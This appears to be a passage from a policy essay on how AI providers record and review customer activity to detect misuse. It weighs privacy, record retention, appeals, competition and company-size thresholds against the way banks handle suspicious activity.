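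When the limit is a number, the service can avoid most of this. It needs a code for the face and a count of cameras, and can delete the pictures and places. The code is still sensitive, but it doesn't show that Lena went to a clinic. Counting doesn't work for Ana, because nobody can connect a translation with a list of addresses without looking at what they contain, so the supplier has to limit who looks. Anthropic's policy is that, by default, no employee can read the records it keeps. A small group of reviewers can open conversations that its software has flagged, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. This helps protect against curious employees, but a court can still order the company to hand over what it has.

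Most of the people in such records will be innocent. A bank that identifies people at a $500 threshold collects many names it never needs. Deleting records after 30 days reduces the intrusion, but an investigator who asks in the third month, as section 314(a) allows with banks, will find nothing.

When banks share suspicions, someone whose deposits merely looked odd could also be turned away several times without learning why. A bank may use what another bank tells it when deciding whether to open an account, and it isn't allowed to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. AI companies don't have to copy this secrecy. OpenAI plans to show business customers the full alerts and let them appeal, which is fairer to honest customers but also warns dishonest ones.

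### Competition

Rivals that exchange information about customers can learn about each other's business, or agree on whom to refuse. They may also define threats in ways that suit them commercially. For example, a copied model may be less safe than the original, but it is also a cheaper competitor. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its members worked out the scope of their sharing with their own experts and lawyers. It would be better for a public body to set the scope, as FinCEN does for banks, because companies outside the Forum have no say in what its members treat as misuse.

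Identity checks, storage and reviewers are also a heavier burden for a small supplier than for a large one. The $1 billion threshold would spare small companies, but a user could take one step of a task to a supplier with no duty to record it. If the law covered every supplier, some small ones might close, and the largest companies would hold even more of everyone's records. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on what the service does, regardless of company size. A two-person business that finds faces in a city's camera footage would have to keep a count, while a translation business of the same size would not. The firm could still get Ana's posts translated without leaving a record, but anyone would find it harder to follow Lena across the city unnoticed.
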